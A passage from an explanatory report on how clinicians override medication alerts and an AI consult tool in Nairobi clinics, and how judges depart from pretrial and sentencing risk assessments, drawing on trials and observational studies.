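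The result also depends on the reviewers' criteria and on which alerts they judged. An overlapping team studied intensive-care alerts from 2009 to 2011 in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) and rated 27 percent of the overrides of kidney alerts appropriate. Poly and colleagues give 87.5 percent for the 2018 study. Doctors' judgment is unlikely to have improved that much. The hospital had replaced its software in between, and Wong, Wright and colleagues found in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017) that the new system raised kidney alerts for routine intravenous electrolyte orders, which doctors had good reason to override.

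Other studies found less harm. A random sample from 47,449 overrides in the 2009–2011 data included 366 cases in which the patient received the drug. There were seven ADEs among them, a rate of 1.9 percent. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary by the US government's patient-safety network, concludes that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and did no harm. Harm was rare per override, but the number of injuries could still be large. If the sample was representative and patients received the drug after half of all the overrides, there would have been about 450 injuries over the three years.

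Wong, Wright and colleagues also looked for harm from 73 overridden alerts about drug pairs that the new software classed as contraindicated, meaning they should never be given together. Patients received both drugs in 43 of these cases, and a pharmacist who read their charts found no ADEs. But finding none in 43 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 7 percent, which is above the overall rate in the 2018 study. The hospital's own experts had also considered most of these pairs less serious, placing only 12 of the 73 alerts in the top severity level of the old system.

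A 2020 study by Edrees and colleagues, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, covered about 16,000 alerts for the drug interactions that experts consider most dangerous. It found 5.1 adverse drug events (ADEs) per 100 overrides reviewed. The reviewers rated only one of 193 overrides of the most severe alerts appropriate. This was almost inevitable, because the hospital had already decided that nobody should be able to prescribe these combinations. When patients received the drugs, ADEs followed 9.4 percent of the inappropriate overrides and 4.3 percent of the appropriate ones. So the reviewers' ratings did predict harm, but inappropriate overrides carried only about twice the risk of appropriate ones, compared with six times in the 2018 study.

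A study of high-dose warnings provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion than its reported result suggests. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, examined 1,418 overrides at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They reported 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, with a p-value below 0.001. These rates exclude overrides after which the patient never received the drug, and they are based on one event in 20 inappropriate overrides and ten in 791 appropriate ones. Fisher's exact test, the method named in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts, so chance could easily explain the difference. With all overrides included, the rate is slightly lower for inappropriate ones, at 0.6 events per 100 against 0.8.

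Patients received the drug after only 13 percent of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 63 percent of the appropriate ones. Wong, Rehr and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves may have caught the errors in time. Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that doctors at the Leuven hospital, which has a formal check of this kind, accepted 79.2 percent of the changes that pharmacists recommended after an override. The same override is probably more dangerous in a clinic where the prescriber works alone.

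The only event after an inappropriate override involved a patient with acute kidney injury. A clinician ordered 2 grams of the antibiotic cefepime every 12 hours, although the hospital's guidelines required a lower dose for the patient's kidney function. The clinician overrode the software's warning that the dose was too high. The senior doctor later noted that the patient's mental state had changed, and the patient was switched to a different antibiotic. Cefepime builds up when the kidneys fail and can cause confusion, so heeding the alert might well have prevented the change. The reviewers rated the event serious but only possibly caused by the drug, because critically ill patients become confused for many reasons. Another patient, who was recovering from kidney injury, showed the same change on a related antibiotic, ceftazidime, after an override that the reviewers had rated appropriate.

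Few studies have checked whether patients were harmed. Only five of the 23 override studies in Poly and colleagues' review assessed adverse drug events (ADEs). All five linked inappropriate overrides to more ADEs, but Wong was the lead author of three of them, including the high-dose study. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of whether alerts work. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing, but only 11 reported patient outcomes. Seven of the 11 found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One of the seven was the Dutch trial of filtered alerts, in which patients also had shorter stays in intensive care. Most of the 69 studies were weak. Randomised trials, the stronger design, found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56).

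### Tiers and hard stops

Since inappropriate overrides seem to carry the greater risk, a hospital might try to make its most important alerts more noticeable or harder to dismiss. In a 2009 paper, Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital that sorted its alerts into tiers by severity with one that did not. Clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34 percent at the other, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

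An acceptance rate of exactly 100 percent suggests that clinicians had no choice. The Level 1 alerts in the old Partners system were hard stops, which doctors could not override. If the tiered hospital had the same rule, its rate is not evidence that severity labels make clinicians pay more attention.

The change of software at Brigham and Women's gives a better idea of what severity labels do on their own, because the new system still displayed interaction alerts by severity but had no hard stops. Wong, Wright and colleagues compared three months under each system in three intensive care units. The number of overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, and the override rate for interactions rose from 72.9 to 97.0 percent. Many of the added alerts were trivial, which would raise the rate even if doctors were just as attentive. But the override rate for warnings about drugs that lengthen the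 QT interval also differed significantly, and the researchers had expected it to stay about the same. They suggest that alert fatigue may have worsened. Another possible reason is that the new system held all its alerts until the doctor signed the orders, then let the doctor dismiss several at once.

Edrees and colleagues' results also suggest that labels have a limited effect. Once doctors could override the former hard stops, they did so 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the other high-priority interactions.

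Hard stops change what doctors prescribe, but they can block treatment that a patient needs. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial published in 2010. The hard stop applied to orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause serious bleeding. The trial included 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. According to HCPLive, clinicians in the intervention group had to call the pharmacy to proceed with the order, while the control group followed the hospitals' usual practice.

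Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that 342 of 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs triggered alerts. Clinicians gave the "desired response" to 57.2 percent of alerts in the near-hard stop group, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the intervention group had gone without a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Some patients waited for the antibiotic, and Bell and colleagues report that the alert also led to warfarin being stopped by accident.

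Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine states that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

Clinicians abandoned 111 of the 194 orders that triggered the near-hard stop. At the control group's rate they would have abandoned about 26, so the stop prevented roughly 85 orders. It also caused four dangerous delays, or about one for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the stop did more good than harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, and the trial was too small to establish that.

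The trial's measure of success also concealed the problem. It counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if that meant giving up on an urgently needed antibiotic. A hard stop makes doctors less likely to reject advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. It therefore suits drug combinations that almost no patient should receive, unlike warfarin with this antibiotic.

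### Persuading clinicians to heed an AI system

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tried to get clinicians to use good advice more often while leaving them free to refuse it. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool based on a large language model that commented on a patient's record when the officer asked. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that officers used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often disregarded correct advice.

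Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the record each time the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell signals moderate concerns, and the officer can open or ignore it. A red pop-up signals a serious concern, and the officer must acknowledge it but can then leave the record unchanged.

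Much of the development work went into avoiding the faults of older alerts. Early versions gave red alerts when a patient's history lacked details that Penda's officers did not normally collect, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse.

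From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so Korom and colleagues could see how often officers corrected a problem without a warning. They compared nearly 40,000 visits and tracked the share "left in red", meaning the tool's last response on at least one part of the record was still red.

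At first, seeing the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red. Penda then fixed a technical fault that had been delaying the alerts and began a campaign to get officers to use them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told each officer in the AI group how their rate compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at 40 percent in the other group. Because the repair and the campaign overlapped, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The officers who ignored the most alerts improved less than the rest and slipped back towards the end.

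Independent doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which visits had involved the AI. In the first month, the AI group made 6 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 4 percent fewer treatment errors, differences that could be due to chance. After the campaign began, the reductions were 16 percent for diagnostic errors and 13 percent for treatment errors. The share of the AI group's visits in which the tool's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that officers also learned from the alerts.

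The results call for caution because the raters saw only the written record, so better notes could have looked like better care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Managers were judging officers by whether the software's final response was red, which could have encouraged officers to edit the record until the colour changed. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

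One officer, Njeri, told a reporter that she believes she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult (Michigan Public, 2026). She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed within days of the first study and reports a trial designed to test whether patients benefit. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group, but the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds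 of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial did not show a benefit, though it does not rule out a modest one.

This trial also included an independent assessment of both the advice and the response, which most studies of drug alerts lack. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, a far higher share than is usual for drug-interaction alerts. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They completely rejected between 16 and 25 percent of the good advice, depending on how many of the other 82 alerts were among the 232 rejections.

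The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers had rejected the advice completely in at most 232 of these, so in at least 484 they had followed some or all of it. The panel rated only 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so the advice itself was seldom the problem. In most of the unjustified responses, the officer probably acted on one part of the advice and ignored another. A log that recorded each alert as either accepted or overridden would not show this kind of under-reliance.

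Officers in the trial received no extra incentive to heed the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues think uneven use may have weakened its effect. The panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. But treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients, so any benefit from better decisions would be hard to detect. Simulations after the trial suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

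## How judges depart from pretrial risk assessments

In some courts, judges reject a risk assessment's advice to release a defendant almost as often as doctors dismiss drug-interaction warnings. Alert fatigue is very unlikely to be the reason, because judges receive one assessment for each defendant rather than a stream of alerts.

### The bail decision and the Public Safety Assessment

Within a few days of an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant on their own recognizance (a promise to return to court), impose conditions such as cash bail, a curfew or electronic monitoring, or keep the defendant in jail. A defendant who cannot pay cash bail also stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges who could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

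Judges are supposed to choose the least restrictive conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public, but they have little time to work out what those are. People who work in four large urban courts estimated that a hearing lasts from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and their most common estimate was five minutes (Esthappan 2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*).

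The Public Safety Assessment turns nine facts into three scores: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour convictions, any earlier felony convictions, any earlier convictions for violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Two scores run from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The developers used about 750,000 cases to set the weight of each fact (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

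The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own decision-making framework for converting the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. The judge gets a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine facts, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation.

A recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a policy choice. If one in six defendants with certain scores later misses court or commits a crime, one county may recommend releasing defendants with those scores while another recommends cash bail, so a judge may reject the recommendation but accept the prediction.

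### The Utah trial

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in four Utah counties to measure how judges respond to the assessment. Judges received the assessment for a randomly chosen half of the defendants. The same judges decided the other cases without it, and the researchers recorded what it would have recommended. The analysis covers 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study.

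Utah judges make this first decision from files, without a hearing, so they do not see the defendant or hear from lawyers. They read the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account of the incident (a paragraph or two), any criminal history they choose to look up and, in this trial, sometimes the assessment. The defendant's manner in court, a common example of private information, therefore could not have influenced these decisions.

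The judges were much harsher than the assessment. In 52.7 percent of cases where they did not have the assessment, and 46.1 percent where they did, they set cash bail although it recommended release. These are shares of all cases, including the roughly one-third in which the assessment advised against release, so judges rejected a higher share of the release recommendations. That share can be calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues report.

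| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment recommended release** | 66.0% of cases | 64.1% of cases |
| Judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| *Share of release recommendations rejected* | *80%* | *72%* |
| **Assessment did not recommend release** | 34.0% of cases | 35.9% of cases |
| Judge released anyway | 5.0% | 5.6% |
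| *Share released against the recommendation* | *15%* | *16%* |

The 80 percent is a baseline rate of disagreement, not strictly an override rate, because those judges never saw the advice. Most studies of overrides lack such a baseline. Of every 100 defendants whom the assessment would have released, judges released 20 on their own and 28 when they saw the recommendation. With more than 3,000 such defendants in each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advice influenced judges, but it changed only about one in ten of the decisions in which they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

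Seeing the assessment made judges more lenient when it recommended release, but not noticeably harsher when it advised against it. Overall, judges released 23.6 percent of defendants when they saw the assessment and 18.3 percent when they did not. They would have released about 64 percent if they had followed every recommendation.

These rates may not hold elsewhere. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who saw the same assessment followed it about 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in Utah. The Utah trial also excluded people whose out-of-state records the software could not read.

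Among defendants with a release recommendation that the judge saw, 14.8 percent of those given cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 11.8 percent of those released. The judges may have picked out slightly riskier people for bail. But bail can itself change whether someone commits another crime, so the raw rates do not show whether the judges were right to override the recommendations.

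### Kentucky's new recommendations

The Utah judges saw scores and recommendations together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Albright could separate them in Kentucky, where judges had risk levels first and recommendations later.

Kentucky used its own assessment at the time, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate range. One earlier felony conviction would have added a point and made the same person high risk. A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of booking and could report the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the score.

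In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases, although about 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk. Albright compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk ones, and found that the law raised the share of the first group who avoided money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31 to about 46 percent. Judges still overrode more than half of the recommendations, so the reform can look like a success or a failure depending on whether one measures the change in decisions or the override rate.

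Part of the increase may have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from a "low risk" label in these cases, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

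Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges avoid some of the blame for a mistake. The public can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble.

The argument can be put as a simple rule. Let *x* be the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, *V* the cost to the judge of that visible mistake, *q* the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

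*x* × *V* > *q* × *J*, or equivalently when *x* > (*q* × *J*) ÷ *V*.

Suppose *q* is one half and a visible mistake is five times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The judge then sets bail for anyone whose risk exceeds 10 percent. If a recommendation to release makes a visible mistake only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. A defendant with an 11 percent risk now avoids bail, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

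This is plausible given research Albright cites by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. But Albright did not measure blame directly. The Kentucky judges may also have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason. Still, the results show that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk.

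### Effects that faded

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have relied on risk assessment tools less as they got used to them, contrary to the drift thesis, which predicts that reliance will grow. According to Esthappan's summary of Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation of the Kentucky law, judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as administrators' support for it waned, fell just as sharply.

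This does not necessarily conflict with Albright's large effect. Albright's main estimate averages the first two years after the law, so it could hide a decline during that period. It also measures how often judges decided not to require money, not how many people left jail. Some defendants would have paid their bail anyway, so a more lenient decision saves them money but does not change whether they go free.

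Virginia uses risk assessment at sentencing, after conviction. The state abolished parole in 1994, and *Assessing Risk* explains that the legislature adopted risk assessment to keep some nonviolent offenders out of prison and so offset longer stays for violent ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the assessments but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The reform produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. A 2019 version of the paper reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

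Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the Virginia decline as a reason to worry less about automation bias in courts. That is partly fair, but courts are an unusual test. Johnson argued that trust grows as people see a system work well, and judges have little chance to see whether a risk score works well. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, and judges remember a low score mainly when the person commits a serious crime. Deference might still grow where operators can easily see that a system is usually right.

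### Who gets harsher treatment

Judges vary widely in how often they follow a risk assessment's advice to release a defendant. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), 15 percent of judges followed such advice less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. The judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict the rate, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation from what they knew about the judges.

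Judges who followed the tool's advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it at a low rate. Defendants reoffended at the same rate in both groups. This is evidence against the idea that the stricter judges were spotting dangers the tool missed, though the comparison is less reliable if the two groups' caseloads differed.

The seriousness of the charge makes a large difference to whether judges follow a risk assessment. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment recommended release on recognizance in 88 percent of cases.

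| Charge in New York City | Assessment recommended release | Judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |

In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges followed the recommendation 30 percent of the time and set bail or ordered detention 41 percent of the time. In the other 29 percent of cases, they apparently chose something in between, such as supervision.

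Judges also followed the advice unequally by race. The New York assessment recommended release at nearly identical rates for Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (78, 78 and 77 percent). Judges followed that recommendation for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. The Data Collaborative for Justice linked the gap to judges' tendency to give too much weight to risk factors correlated with race. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation when the defendant had earlier convictions, past warrants or no stable home, even though the assessment already accounts for criminal history and living situation.

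In a RAND study, Anwar and colleagues similarly found that judges often departed from the advice because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool does. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the advice more often.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites earlier research finding that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool widened the racial gap in pretrial release and did not increase releases overall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants in Virginia received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. They suggest that bias against an out-group may be the cause. Differences between courts, or facts about the crime missing from the data, could also have contributed.

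Human discretion does not always widen racial gaps. Pruss describes a Pennsylvania system that scores reports of child neglect. The staff who screened calls there made the gap between Black and white children smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. Existing gaps can also stay about the same when judges follow a tool's advice unequally. Lawson and colleagues examined 21 articles and found little evidence that introducing risk assessments had changed racial disparities, although few of the studies were strong.

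### What judges say about the scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Few judges always trusted or always rejected the scores. Most used them selectively, often to justify a decision.

In the court that Esthappan observed, the judge usually opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the decisions. The judge mentioned the score when it supported the ruling, and otherwise said "despite" the score and gave a brief reason. One judge admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted in jail. Judges in one county spoke of a newspaper rule against making a decision that would put them in the paper the next day.

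This suggests that people sometimes agree with an algorithm without relying on it. The Utah trial avoids this problem because it shows what the judges did without the assessment.

The interviews also suggest a risk of over-reliance. One judge found the scores most useful when there was no time to read the file, and described turning straight to the page with the number on it. This is close to what the drift thesis predicts, though the same judge otherwise wanted to know the reasons behind a high score. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how often judges do this.

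Since July 2020, Pennsylvania's courts have been supposed to consult a sentencing tool that scores defendants from 0 to 18 on their risk of reconviction. Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. The commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

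Judges dismissed this tool mainly because it gave them almost no information. After years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias, the commission had stopped showing judges the score. For people at low or high risk, the judge saw only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing. For everyone else, the judge saw "NA". Even judges who called themselves supporters of risk assessment dismissed the tool, and most of the judges interviewed wanted more data at sentencing, so distrust of algorithms was not the main cause.

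Even that suggestion was often unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny County, judges said the reports mostly contained facts they could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could take 60 days, and the defendant might have to wait in jail. Some judges did not know where to find the recommendation. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they probably knew more about risk assessment than their colleagues, so awareness across the state may have been even lower.

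Judges' general descriptions of their own behaviour may be unreliable. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the assessment's recommendations. That might be accurate in courts that mostly handle misdemeanours, but it is far from what the Utah judges did.

### Three reasons for departing

A judge may consider the advice and still depart from it because they use a different threshold, have another lawful aim or disagree about the risk.

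A judge may accept the prediction but apply a different threshold, tolerating less risk than the framework does. The clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, which recommended leniency for scores below 14. Albright calculates that the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4 to match the share of defendants whom judges were already releasing without money bail. The judge's threshold may reflect a sincere view about public safety or, as in Albright's model, a fear of blame.

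Judges must also have been using something other than the score to tell defendants apart, because a stricter threshold cannot fully explain their decisions. If they had ranked defendants in the order of their scores and only set a lower cutoff for money bail, nearly everyone with the lowest score would have avoided it. Before the Kentucky law, only about 60 percent of defendants with a score of zero avoided money bail, as did 18 percent of those with a score of 13. Differences between strict and lenient judges would blur the cutoff, but they can hardly account for money bail in 40 percent of the cases with no risk points. The Utah judges likewise released 16 percent of the defendants with a recommendation against release, while setting bail for 72 percent of those with a recommendation for release.

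Other lawful aims matter most at sentencing, where a judge may consider what punishment the crime deserves as well as the risk of reoffending. Risk tools tend to give young people high scores because youth is associated with reoffending. Virginia's judges were often more lenient with young defendants than the tool advised, and following it strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences, according to Pruss. Stevenson and Doleac interpret the systematic departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. On that reading, failing to reduce reoffending does not make these overrides errors. The legal aims of a bail hearing are narrower, so setting bail as a form of punishment is much harder to justify.

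A judge may also doubt that bail would help. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what will happen if the defendant goes free, not whether bail would change it. Bail makes no difference to people who would commit a crime either way or not at all. It would prevent a crime by others, and it might cause one by someone who would otherwise have committed none. This is a good reason to release some high-risk defendants for whom bail would do nothing, but it is a poor defence of the most common override, setting bail for a low-risk defendant, because there is less crime to prevent.

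Judges who disagree about the risk itself sometimes rely on facts that the tool leaves out. One judge told Esthappan that the local assessment did not account for weapons, and later ordered detention for a low-scoring defendant charged with a battery involving an extended magazine. The same judge routinely dismissed high scores that rested on old records, and gave the example of a 62-year-old found with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. At other times, judges reweigh facts that the tool has already counted, and the New York and RAND findings suggest this is common. Adding weight for an old conviction that is already in the score counts it twice, unless the tool gave it too little weight.

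Court records seldom show which of these reasons led a judge to depart from the assessment. A Kentucky judge who told the court officer "flight risk" might have known something about the defendant, wanted to avoid blame, or needed a phrase to complete the call.

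## Whether judges' departures make decisions better or worse

Even when nobody knows why a judge overrode a risk assessment, a court can see how the override turned out if the judge released the defendant. It can't do this for jailed defendants, because nobody learns what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If judges use private information well, most of the people they release against the advice will behave, and most of the people they jail against it would have caused trouble if released. A court can check only the first of these predictions.

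### What court records leave out

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would have released a slightly different 80. "Misconduct" here means a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | Unknown |
| Judge and algorithm both jail | 10 | Unknown |

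The misconduct rate under the judge's decisions is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. The rate under the algorithm's decisions depends on how ten people who spent the whole period in jail would have behaved if released. If all ten would have behaved, the rate is 9 out of 80, or 11 percent, and if none would have, it is 19 out of 80, or 24 percent. The algorithm's rate is lower than the judge's only if fewer than three of the ten would have misbehaved, and the court has no record of how many would have.

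Judges may jail people for good reasons that the score misses. A defendant who has threatened a witness, for example, is more dangerous than others with the same score. Assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores would then make the algorithm look better than it is. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had followed the state's sentencing tool.

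Misconduct rates also depend on how lenient a judge is. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will have a lower rate of misconduct among those released than one who releases nine in ten, even if both are equally good at predicting behaviour. Researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They rank defendants by risk score and simulate releasing them, lowest score first, until the algorithm has released as many people as the judge did.

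Suppose the official recommendations would release 85 of 100 defendants, and a judge releases only the 70 with the lowest risk scores. The judge has overridden 15 recommendations, but the algorithm would pick the same 70 people at that release rate, so the misconduct rates are identical. The overrides reflect a stricter threshold, not a difference in skill. If the judge instead picks a different 70 and they misbehave less often than the algorithm's 70, the judge is the better predictor.

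### The simulation that started the debate

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model trained to predict misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

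In simulations, releasing people according to the model cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. A model trained only to imitate the judges also outperformed them. This suggests much of the problem was inconsistency, since such a model reproduces the judges' general habits without their variation from case to case.

These gains rest on several assumptions. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of people whom strict judges jail, which shows how such people behave when released. There was no such evidence for the people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried various assumptions about them. They also assumed that judges aimed to prevent flight and new arrests, as the law required.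 The most important assumption in practice is that the court follows the model's recommendations. Judges who receive a score as advice often ignore it, as the Utah trial showed, so a court that merely adopted such a model should expect much smaller gains.

### Sixty-two judges who could override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) is a study of judges who already had an algorithm's advice. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, and some may have changed before publication, but the main result also appears in the published abstract.

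The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own algorithm scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and their risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail only for people with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report also listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer.

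Defendants stayed in jail in 12 percent of the cases where the algorithm recommended release, and went free in 54 percent of those where it recommended detention. The overall override rate was 18 percent, far below the rates in Utah, partly because Angelova and colleagues counted what happened to the defendant rather than what the judge ordered. They counted someone who paid bail as released, whereas the Utah researchers counted any cash bail as a departure from a recommendation to release. In the mid-Atlantic city, 37 percent of the people who went free had been given monetary conditions, which the algorithm never recommended.

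The researchers used the rotation of judges to estimate the missing outcomes. The court runs day and night and judges work in shifts, so which judge people get, among those arrested at the same time and place, is more or less chance. Different judges therefore see defendants of about the same average risk.

The researchers next took everyone below a certain score and plotted, for each judge, the share of these defendants who were released against the share of those released who misbehaved. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. No outcomes are missing at that rate, so the line gives the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. Some judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line did not extend far beyond the data. The researchers repeated this for a series of cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at release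 rates from just under 70 percent to 100 percent, which let them compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

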